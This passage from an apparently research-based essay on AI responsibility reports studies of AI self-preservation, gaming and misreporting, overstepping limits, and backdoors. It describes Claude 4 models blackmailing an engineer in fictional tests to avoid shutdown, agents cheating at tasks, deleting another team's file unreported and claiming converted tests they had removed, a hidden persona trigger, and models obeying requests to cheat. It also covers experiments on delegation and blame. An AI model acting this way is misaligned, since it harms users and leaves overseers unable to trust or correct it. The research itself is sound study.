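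Schreiber and Goldstein go further and call emergent misalignment avoidable. They saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned the coding task before its other answers deteriorated. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. But a developer can stop in time only if it is already testing for the problem. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, however, tried 29 training schedules on one model and one subject, and found none that fitted the training data as well while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere.

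### One sentence of permission

In these experiments, researchers deliberately chose harmful or peculiar examples. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking could have a similar effect in training much like that used for the company's products (discussed by Dubiński and colleagues). Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved badly in other settings. When the researchers stated in the training prompts that reward hacking was allowed, the bad behaviour spread much less.

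The technique, called inoculation prompting, presents the cheating as something a well-behaved assistant might do in the circumstances, rather than trying to stop it. The usual explanation is that a model learns to be the sort of assistant that breaks rules when it is trained to cheat against its instructions, but not when it has permission. This would also explain why Betley's models stayed well behaved when the user had asked for insecure code.

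A single sentence a developer writes can therefore change how a model behaves in situations the sentence doesn't mention. This makes it difficult to argue that a developer's early choices have little influence many layers later. The influence can also be hard to predict, because giving a model permission to cheat would intuitively seem to make it worse.

Adding an instruction during training may also leave a hidden problem behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When a question used a distinctive format from the training data, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler unless the test included the same instruction. When it did,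 nearly all the answers made the claim. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could have the same effect, so a deployer who added one to a system prompt as a precaution would have no way of knowing that it might trigger the behaviour.

The danger is probably smaller in Anthropic's method, where the model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to tell obvious lies, using answers it had written itself. It showed wider misbehaviour only when given the exact training instruction, and then in 11.6% of answers. The rate was 21.6% when another model had written the training answers.

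### Which lessons carry over

Developers also need to know whether good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes did serious wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, to achieve a goal or avoid being shut down. The team considered whether something in the training had rewarded this, but concluded instead that the safety training had left a gap. Nearly all of it had consisted of conversations, while the test gave the model tools and let it act.

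Their first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 cases very similar to the test, in all of which the assistant behaved well. They compared this with other kinds of training:

| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with good behaviour | 15% |
| Near-copies, with good behaviour and ethical reasons for it | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | about 1% |
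| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Training on the advice took about one twenty-eighth as much text as training on the largest set of near-copies and worked as well, even though the assistant in the advice never had to act. The models trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader assessment. Those trained on near-copies had mostly learned to pass the test. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on near-copies risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

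Anthropic built the models, designed the test and judged the answers, so an outside replication would be valuable. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other companies might get different results and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They also don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Their diagnosis is nevertheless useful for assigning responsibility, because it identifies a human decision behind behaviour that looks from outside like nobody's choice. According to the company's own engineers, the chatbot's blackmail happened largely because people gave the model tools before they had trained it to behave well with them. Organisations make the same kind of decision when they put a person into conditions that the person's training did not cover.

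### The rate and the instance

Some failures will remain even after careful training, and a developer can measure how often they occur. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

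In one of the cases Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a store of files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Nobody could have predicted that deletion in detail. But suppose a company gives a model with Astra's rate 1,000 tasks of this sort. It should expect about eight cheats, and the chance of none is

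0.992¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

Still, a prediction that the model would cheat on a particular task would be wrong more than 99% of the time. As with Hilbert's dice, the developer can know how often the model will cheat without being able to predict on which tasks, but these numbers come from real models.

The distinction is weaker at high rates. Someone who predicted that Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on its next run would be right more often than not. The distinction also depends on how the cheating is spread across scenarios. A rate of 8% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 and never in the rest. In the second case, anyone who looked at the results for each scenario could also predict the instance.

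The cheating rates of three Google models differ by more than 50 percentage points, so developers seem able to build agents that don't cheat heavily. A company that buys the worst of the three after the results are public will find it difficult to claim that it didn't know about the cheating.

### From the test to the customer

A failure rate measured before release applies to the test conditions, which customers rarely reproduce. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. It found severe cases of overstating success in around 2% of sessions and severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2%. One agent removed a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. These figures confirm that such failures happen outside laboratories, but they cannot confirm Gray Swan's ranking because the two studies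 define the failures differently.

Agents may also behave worse when they work with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid told some of them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated before seeing any work by a teammate. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, though they rarely did so when working alone. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A developer that tests its agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they will cheat when a customer runs a hundred of them together.

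A model can also pass a test and still have the fault the test is meant to detect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. But when they asked for answers formatted as program code, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. To find this fault, a tester would have to guess which detail of a customer's request resembled the bad part of the training data.

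Some cheating escapes detection. AISI uses a language model to look for cheating and treats its figures as minimum estimates, and NIST, the American standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own counts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts that software can automatically recognise whenever an agent takes one. This makes the count reliable, but only for shortcuts that somebody thought to plant.

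The rate at which a model cheats also does not measure harm. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays the same. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that minor cheating is a sign of worse behavior when more is at stake. Emergent misalignment lends this view some support, but a score on ordinary tasks cannot be used to determine how much worse the behavior would be.

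Finally, the developer often doesn't know what the deployer will add. The invoice assistant's developer could have measured how often the model threatened simulated customers, but to measure how often it would report them through a web browser, the developer would have had to think of giving it one. The deployer, which added the browser, could have tested the assistant on a few hundred invented accounts, including some in dispute, before using it on real ones.

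## Experiments on people who give instructions to machines

A company can test how often its model breaks rules, but the model's users may also behave differently because a machine will carry out their wishes. Someone who would never report an honest florist as a defaulter might still ask a machine for a shorter list of debts and not ask how it shortened the list. Psychologists and economists have looked for this effect in simple games played for small sums of money.

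*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments in four main studies. In most of them, a principal (the person on whose behalf an agent acts) can earn more if the agent lies.

### Rules, examples and a dial

The first two studies used a die-roll task. In each of ten rounds, participants saw a die roll on a screen and reported the number, earning one US cent for a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on up to six cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported a six every time earned 60. Hundreds of earlier studies used versions of this task, and cheating in it predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

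In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a simple program report for them and differed only in how they instructed it. The first wrote rules, entering the number the program should report for each face of the die. The second picked one of three sets of training examples, in which the reports were always honest, sometimes too high or always six. The third set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Study 2, with 801 people, was the same except that participants could decline to delegate. The results below cover those who delegated and the group that had no program.

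| Who or what reported the rolls | Honest participants, both studies |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program following her rules | about 75% |
| A program trained on her choice of examples | about 50% |
| A program following her setting of the dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort with seeing themselves as dishonest. A participant who enters "6" for a roll of 1 has to state the lie herself. If she turns a dial towards profit, the program generates the false reports, and she can tell herself that she never asked for them. The researchers call this plausible deniability.

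But she could hardly have been unaware of what would happen. When the researchers showed the sets of examples to a separate group, that group's most common predictions of the trained program's behaviour were correct. There is also no honest way to earn more than 35 cents in this game. Although the extra layer made a lie easier to request, someone who set the dial to maximum profit would be hard to place below "knowingly" on the *Model Penal Code*'s scale of fault.

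Vagueness cannot explain all of the results. The rules left nothing vague, yet a quarter of the people who wrote them cheated, compared with one in twenty of those who reported for themselves. Köbis and colleagues had not anticipated this. They had also predicted that more people in Study 2 would delegate when the interface was vaguer, but about half delegated with each interface. People took advantage of deniability when they had it, but they don't seem to have sought it. Participants' answers to questions about guilt and responsibility showed no clear pattern, so the explanation is inferred from what people chose.

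The 15% figure also needs some care, because the researchers counted every position short of "maximize accuracy" as cheating. With only one honest position out of seven, people turning the dial at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But they were not choosing at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent. That is at least 28% of everyone who used it, twice what chance would produce. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. The effect of the dial is therefore real, although many of the people counted as cheats asked for only some of the extra money.

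### Asking in words

People now give most of their instructions to AI systems in ordinary language. In Study 3, 390 people wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a chatbot, and also reported the rolls themselves. About 25% of the instructions asked for dishonesty, judging by the numbers participants said they expected the agent to report. This is close to the result for explicit rules and far below the roughly 85% for the dial. People did not ask for significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human agent.

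Köbis and colleagues had listed ordinary language among the interfaces that allow vague commands, and had wrongly predicted that people using it would give more dishonest instructions to machines than to other people. One likely reason for the result is that a person with an empty text box has to find her own words for what she wants. Typing "Please cheat" is as uncomfortable as writing a dishonest rule. The dial already had "maximize profit" printed on it, so the participant only had to turn the dial to it, and she may have assumed that the researchers considered any option they offered acceptable.

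The experiments cannot separate these explanations. Researchers could do so by adding a "maximize profit" button to the text box and seeing whether people who avoid writing such a request would still click it. Comparing the dial with the text box is also less reliable than comparing it with the rules, because the dial and the text box were tested in separate studies. Everyone in Study 3 instructed both kinds of agent and also did the reporting themselves, so some may have tried to be consistent.

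People can be vague in writing. Independent raters judged 40% of the instructions to be dishonest, mostly because they saw requests for partial cheating that the writers had not acknowledged. Either the writers understated what they wanted or the raters read too much into the instructions.

The die game doesn't show that ordinary language keeps people honest, because in that game it is difficult to tell an agent what to do without mentioning how it should report the numbers. The bookkeeper typed "reduce unpaid invoices" into a text box, but she was setting a goal, which left the assistant about as much freedom as the dial did. The important difference seems to be how much the principal has to spell out.

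A deployer largely controls this. It could give the billing assistant a slider from "gentle" to "maximum recovery", or make the bookkeeper choose which steps the assistant may take against a customer. If the die-roll results carry over, the slider would lead to more mistreatment of florists, even with the same model and the same bookkeepers. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim not to know how a machine will interpret an instruction. They also suggest always giving people the option of doing the task themselves, which 74% of the participants in Studies 3 and 4 said they would prefer in future.

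### Agents that refuse

Whether a dishonest instruction causes harm depends on whether the agent follows it. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents and offered them up to 50 cents for reporting what the principal wanted. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. When the principal wanted full cheating, 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. The agents did not know whether an instruction was meant for a person or a machine, and the gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions written for the other.

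Of the 390 principals, 55 asked the machine to cheat fully. At these rates, human agents would have carried out about 23 of those 55 requests, and GPT-4 about 51, more than twice as many. Replacing a human agent with a machine removes a layer at which somebody might have objected.

The researchers then gave such requests to four models, with and without a warning. Without one, Llama 3.3 complied in 79% of cases, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98%. The mildest warning said that dishonesty violates principles of fairness. Another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strictest forbade misreporting "under any circumstances". The researchers put each warning either in the system prompt or at the end of the principal's message.

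GPT-4 usually refused to cheat after any of the warnings, wherever they appeared, but the three newer models usually went on cheating unless the strictest warning came at the end of the principal's message. This is a problem for deployers, who normally control the system prompt, where the warnings worked less well, and who would have to know in advance which kind of dishonesty to forbid. A user who wants the machine to cheat will not add the warning herself, although a deployer's software could add it automatically.

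Study 4 replaced the die roll with a tax declaration. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross, a charity most of them strongly supported. This time principals asked for slightly more dishonesty from machines. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the principals' income and human agents to declare 85.0%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and independent raters could not detect it in the wording of the instructions. Human agents complied with 26% of requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61%. Warnings again reduced cheating in most cases, and the strictest one worked best when it came at the end of the principal's message.

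The newest of these models dates from December 2024, so the compliance rates are out of date. More recent experiments mostly measure cheating that nobody asked for. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating, and they cheated in 64.4% of 2,640 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated in 1.7%, and three later Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.5, released in April, always cheated. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found a similar divide in teams of agents. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, even when a teammate did, while GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated.

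Current models therefore differ from one another far more on these tasks than the four older ones did on the die rolls. The coding results cannot be used to estimate how many of today's models would fill in a false tax return, because a model that never cheats on its own initiative might still obey an order to cheat. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) separates a model's tendency to deceive when it has an incentive from its ability to deceive on instruction, and finds large differences between models in that tendency.

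Warnings may still help current models. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports another set of experiments with impossible coding tasks. A "guardian cue" (in criminology, a guardian is someone whose presence discourages an offence) lowered the odds of cheating by 40%, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance and may be due to chance.

### Delegating to people

People delegated self-interested decisions to one another long before they had AI. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The principals did not have to order anyone to be stingy, because they could hire whichever agents shared the least.

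Köbis and colleagues saw the same kind of selection in a supplementary study, in which principals chose an agent after looking at its past reports of die rolls. The principals preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Choosing an agent may be even more deniable than turning a dial, since the principal gives no dishonest instruction. A wholesaler could do the same by buying whichever billing assistant clears debts fastest, without asking how.

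People may also delegate to avoid punishment. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could split 20 points equally or choose an unfair split that gave nine points each to A and B and one point each to the other two. A could also let B choose, and B gained as much as A from the unfair split. In some sessions, one of the other two players could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the other three.

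Only 17% of A players delegated when nobody could punish them, but 56% did when somebody could. The groups were small, with 35 and 36 A players, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. Delegating also reduced punishment, since A players who chose the unfair split themselves received 4.27 punishment points on average, while those who let B choose it received 1.31. In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die. A received 2.98 points when the die produced the unfair split, so delegating to the die reduced punishment less than delegating to a person did.

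In the sessions with punishment, delegation hardly changed how often the outcome was unfair. The unfair split occurred in 38% of groups when A had to choose and in 39% when A could delegate, because three-fifths of the B players who got the choice were fair. B acted as a check on A, much like the human agents who refused to lie about die rolls. Hamman's principals could avoid this check by choosing their agents, and a sufficiently obedient machine may not provide one.

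Acting through a machine can also make people less selfish. As its title indicates, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found this effect in a game about a danger that threatens a whole group. A player in such a game has a selfish reason to want everyone to cooperate, whereas nobody in the die-roll task gains from honesty. The effect of delegation probably depends on what the person wants from the machine.

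### From participants to designers

The interfaces in the die-roll studies resemble the ways programmers have instructed computers: written rules, training examples and an objective. But Köbis and colleagues tested American adults recruited online, not engineers, so the studies do not show whether an engineer who writes an objective function will tolerate more wrongdoing than one who writes rules. The participants worked alone and kept the proceeds. An engineer has colleagues who may object, leaves a trail of documents, and earns a salary that may not depend on whether any one customer pays. Colleagues could also make harm more likely if each assumes that another has checked the objective.

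A more important difference is what each group knew. The participants had a good idea of what the program would do, and it could only make more profit by lying more. The engineers who rewarded a shorter list of unpaid invoices could think of several honest ways to shorten it, so their vague objective may have been an oversight. The experiments can't show how often designers choose vagueness because it is convenient, but they do give a court a reason to ask. If a company's staff discussed the dishonest shortcut and then left the objective unchanged, their vagueness begins to look like the participants' use of the dial.

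The stakes were also small. The most anyone could gain by cheating on the die rolls was 25 cents, and people might be more careful, or greedier, with larger sums. Bartling and Fischbacher's A players could gain 12 Swiss francs (then almost $10) from the unfair split, still far less than is at stake in a product launch. The 95% honesty rate may also be unusually high, because Köbis and colleagues displayed the rolls on a screen. Participants therefore knew their reports could be checked, and people tend to be more honest in this version than when they roll a die in private.

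### Agency laundering

The experiments measure what people do when delegation offers them an excuse. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, explain what is wrong with using the excuse on other people. They compare it to mixing illegal cash with a legitimate business's takings, so that nobody can see where it came from. On their definition, someone launders their agency when all of the following are true:

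1. They are morally responsible for some matter.
2. They ensure that another person, process or machine plays a part in causing what happens.
3. They imply that it has some morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far they caused the outcome themselves.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for events that they are responsible for.

In their main example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but doesn't want to face the colleagues who teach it. The head gives the decision to a committee whose members all want to abolish the subject too, and later tells the angry colleagues that the committee decided. If the head had set up the committee out of a belief in democratic government, the committee might still have abolished the subject, but there would have been no laundering. The head would owe people an explanation only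 for setting up the committee, and could honestly give one.

Rubel and colleagues use the definition to distinguish two practices at Uber. Its app reminded drivers how close they were to their earnings goals, which kept them working longer. The company explained this openly, so this was not laundering. The app also predicted when high demand would raise fares, and sometimes so many drivers responded that the extra supply kept fares normal. Uber's chief executive at the time said that the market set the higher fares. This was a poor account of Uber's role, because the company had designed the pricing system and sent the drivers.

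Another of their examples is less convincing. In 2017, journalists found that Facebook's automated system let advertisers target people who had listed antisemitic interests, and suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. A senior executive replied that the company had never intended or anticipated such use. Rubel and colleagues accept that this was true but still call it laundering, because Facebook drew attention to its algorithms and away from its decision to run them with little supervision. But Facebook may only have been careless, unlike the head of department, who knew what the committee would decide. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether anyone can launder their agency by accident. Negligence seems a better description when a company did not know, unless it keeps using the algorithm as an excuse after people ask about the supervision.

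Rubel and colleagues also argue that talk of a responsibility gap can be a way of laundering. A toy maker that sells an insufficiently tested robot, and then says that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have foreseen an injury, is using Matthias's argument to avoid questions about the testing. This does not refute Matthias, and Rubel and colleagues take no position on whether real gaps exist. But it is a good reason to examine a company's decisions before accepting its claim that nobody could have known.

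Under this definition, laundering depends on obscuring something. Yet the players in Zurich who assigned punishment knew all the rules and could see that A had chosen to delegate, and they still punished A only lightly.

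## Experiments on how people assign blame afterwards

The Zurich players judged someone who had shared out 20 points unfairly. In more recent experiments, people judge someone whose AI has committed a crime. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, report five of these experiments with British and American adults recruited online.

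The participants read about a fictional investigation. Henry Brown, an ordinary user, asks a powerful AI to "generate money quickly" and says nothing about breaking the law. The AI works out that hacking would be the most efficient method and breaks into hundreds of bank accounts, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. Participants rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution.

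The 50 people in the first experiment gave the AI an average causal rating of 80.4 and Brown 42.2. Their average blame ratings were 78.4 for the AI and 45.0 for Brown. The causal ratings for Brown varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

### Who thought of the crime

In the second experiment, Carro and Lagnado varied how specific Brown's instructions were. When he told the AI to make money by hacking the bank, the order reversed, with participants rating him at 82.0 as a cause and the AI at 62.2. The AI carried out the hack in both stories, so closeness to the harm alone doesn't explain the ratings. But this version also called Brown "malicious", and that word alone may have raised his rating.

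In another version, the AI chose the goal as well. Brown only mentioned that he hoped to fund a political campaign, and the AI inferred that money would increase its own influence. Participants rated the AI at 78.1 and Brown at 48.0, almost the same as when he had asked for money and the AI had chosen only the means (79.5 and 50.9). The similarity is odd, since Brown requested nothing in this version. Some participants may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure. Hilbert traces responsibility back to whoever chose the objective, but these participants seem to have cared more about who thought of the hacking.

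Participants also judged people more severely than machines in the same position. In a third experiment, the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. When the AI told him to hack the bank, participants rated him at 84.4 and the AI at 56.3. They had also rated him higher than the AI when he gave the criminal order. When the AI asked only for money and Brown thought of the hacking, they rated him at 92.7 and the AI at 27.4. Across the four positions, the human's causal rating was between 13 and 26 points higher than the AI's in the same role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse, though they did not measure how much control participants thought the human or the AI had.

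### Adding the developer

The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, Brown asked only for money and went grocery shopping while the AI worked. The developer had skipped security tests that, according to experts, could have predicted the failure. Participants rated the developer's causal role at 81.8, the AI's at 73.3 and Brown's at 38.1. In the other version, Brown ordered the hack, and the developer had learned from its tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated Brown's causal role at 85.7, the developer's at 77.9 and the AI's at 54.3.

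The developer acted long before the losses, yet participants considered it about as much of a cause as whoever thought of the hacking. They thought a developer that skipped the tests was less able to foresee the harm than one that ignored the results (61.7 against 80.8), but they blamed the two about equally (82.2 against 77.8). The *Model Penal Code* would usually treat ignoring a known danger as worse than failing to look for one. If jurors think like these participants, a company would gain little by avoiding tests that might reveal a problem.

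Carro and Lagnado report that adding the developer lowered Brown's causal rating from 50.9 to 38.1 but did not significantly change the AI's. The evidence that Brown's rating fell is weak, because the two figures come from different experiments. The 50.9 comes from the second experiment, where every version mentioned his political campaign, and the 38.1 comes from the fourth, which left the campaign out. The first experiment is a closer match to the fourth, and his rating there was 42.2, so the difference could easily be chance. But the shopping trip in the fourth experiment gave participants a new reason to criticise Brown, which may have hidden a larger fall.

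Carro and Lagnado also say that their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap. That claim is too strong, because the developer was careless in both stories. Matthias's argument is strongest when everyone has taken proper care, and none of the five experiments included a developer that had tested its system properly and acted on the results. Matthias also asked whether blame would be fair, which is different from whether people would assign it.

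### One AI described as two parts

The fifth experiment provides the most direct evidence that extra layers reduce perceived responsibility. Participants read that AI agents typically have two components, a language model that interprets the request and plans the steps, and a tool that carries them out. In one version of the story, Brown again asked only for money, the language model planned the hack, and the tool transferred the funds.

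Brown's causal rating was 25.0, about half what it had been in the second experiment. His blame rating was 28.2 rather than 49.7, although he had made the same request. When he specified the hacking, describing the AI as two parts did not help him:

| Who or what the story described | Brown's causal rating when he gave only the goal | Brown's causal rating when he specified the hacking |
|---|---|---|
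| Brown and the AI | 50.9 | 82.0 |
| Brown, the AI and a careless developer | 38.1 | 85.7 |
| Brown, a language model and an acting tool | 25.0 | 88.7 |

Participants could have given everyone 100, so the extra component did not force them to lower Brown's rating. They called him less of a cause even though, if anything, they thought the harm depended on him more. They put the likelihood of the losses without him at 31.4, compared with 41.0 when the story described a single AI. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would not fall in this way, because it stays at 1 for anything the harm depended on, however many components come afterwards.

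Dividing the AI into a language model and a tool that acts reduced its responsibility much less than the reported drop suggests. Carro and Lagnado report that the AI's causal rating fell from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone. The tool was rated 78.4, nearly as high as the undivided AI.

The comparison has weaknesses. Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to the stories, and participants in the fifth experiment were almost eight years older on average. Only the earlier story mentioned the political campaign. The fall is 17 points rather than 26 when compared with the first experiment, which did not mention the campaign, though that is still too large to attribute to chance. The longer story also explained more about how the AI worked, which may have drawn attention away from Brown. Researchers could test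 this by randomly assigning people to equally long stories with one, two or five components.

Even so, the result fits well with what Köbis and colleagues found about people who give instructions. Their participants seem to have used a vague dial to avoid feeling responsible for a lie, and outsiders seem willing to similarly excuse someone who lets a machine choose the means.

### More blame for machines, or less?

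Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people generally judge machines less harshly. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that made its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether people fell ill.

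Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution made by far the largest difference to blame. Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee, but they blamed the robot less than either when people fell ill. They even blamed the robot somewhat less when people fell ill than when nobody did, though this difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it did not. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible, but they leave the question open.

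In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) gave 198 people six stories about crashes in which either a person or a machine had made the same driving mistake. Participants blamed the machine more. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) studied cars with two drivers, one in control and one who could override the other. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether it was a person or a machine. When both failed to avoid a pedestrian, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

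Sharing control with a human seems to have reduced the machine's blame. Participants rated the driving machine's blame at 68.0 when a second machine failed to intervene, and at 57.2 when a person failed to intervene in the same error. The effect did not appear when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

The studies therefore disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Franklin and colleagues replaced a human driver with a machine, while Awad and colleagues had the two share control. This does not fully explain the disagreement, because Stuart and Kneer also replaced one agent with another and found that people blamed the robot less. People may expect different things of machines in pollution cases than in road accidents.

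The results also depend on how researchers ask about blame. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found that people blame an AI more when they think it has a humanlike mind. Joo encouraged this belief in some cases by giving the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants who saw the AI as more humanlike blamed the company less when they had to divide a fixed total of blame, but not when they rated each party separately. A company that gives its chatbot a personality could therefore receive a smaller share of fault when a jury has to divide it into percentages, even if the jurors think no better of the company.

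### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator can take the blame even if she had little control over it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers and draws attention away from people who had more control.

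*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) provides strong evidence for the claim in its title. The researchers told 250 people about a car that drives itself successfully for a long time, then meets a situation it cannot handle and asks the driver to take over at once. The driver fails and the car crashes. In some versions the driver had been reading news articles, and in others his mind had wandered to his holiday plans.

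Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but held him slightly more responsible than an attentive one. Their ratings did not differ significantly between drivers who were reading and those who were daydreaming. Beckers and colleagues estimate that, on a 100-point scale, responsibility ratings were 65 points lower for the car and 56 points lower for its manufacturer than for the driver. Yet supervising a machine for long periods is known to make people's attention drift, and the manufacturer chose a design that relied on the driver staying attentive.

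*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes similar judgements of a nurse who works with an AI that sorts patients by urgency. The system misclassifies a patient, who dies. Participants held the nurse far more responsible if she had any role in the decision than if she had none, but it made little difference whether she had to approve every decision or could only step in when necessary. When the hospital had failed to design the system for proper human control, participants held its IT staff and board more responsible, but the nurse no less so.

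Having a choice may be enough to attract this kind of responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants rated a person overseeing an AI differently when she had several actions available rather than one, but whether she had two, four or six made no significant difference. Their ratings of the developer did not change significantly in any condition.

Brown is a partial exception to Elish's account. He was the nearest human in most of Carro and Lagnado's stories, but when he gave only a goal, participants rated the AI well above him. Even when the developer had said that users were expected to supervise the AI continuously, and Brown had gone shopping instead, participants considered him much less of a cause than the developer. This may be because people already think of drivers and nurses as in charge, while Brown was using a consumer product. The story also spelled out what the developer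 had done wrong, whereas Beckers and colleagues mentioned no particular failing by the car's manufacturer.

In the invoice case, the bookkeeper is more like Brown than like the driver, because she typed a goal and left. If the deployer had required her to approve each form, she would have had a real chance to save the florist's loan. But if she had been asked to approve four hundred forms a day, she might have become the crumple zone, since people would see that she had clicked "approve" and might not ask whether anyone could have read them all.

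### What a jury does with the AI's share

American juries often have to divide fault into percentages, which can determine who gets paid. A court cannot order an AI system to pay damages, so jurors must assign any fault they would like to give it to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault in stories about AI, such as one in which a system deletes a company's data. Of the 190 whose answers passed a check, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story.

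Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had given identical answers about a leaked manuscript, but they reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
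| Second juror, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the deployer, and the second divided it among the other parties roughly in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's and the user's shares to make up for the AI's removal, and reduced the deployer's. If the loss was $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share of fault, the victim would recover $90,000 under the first juror's answer and $75,000 under the third's.

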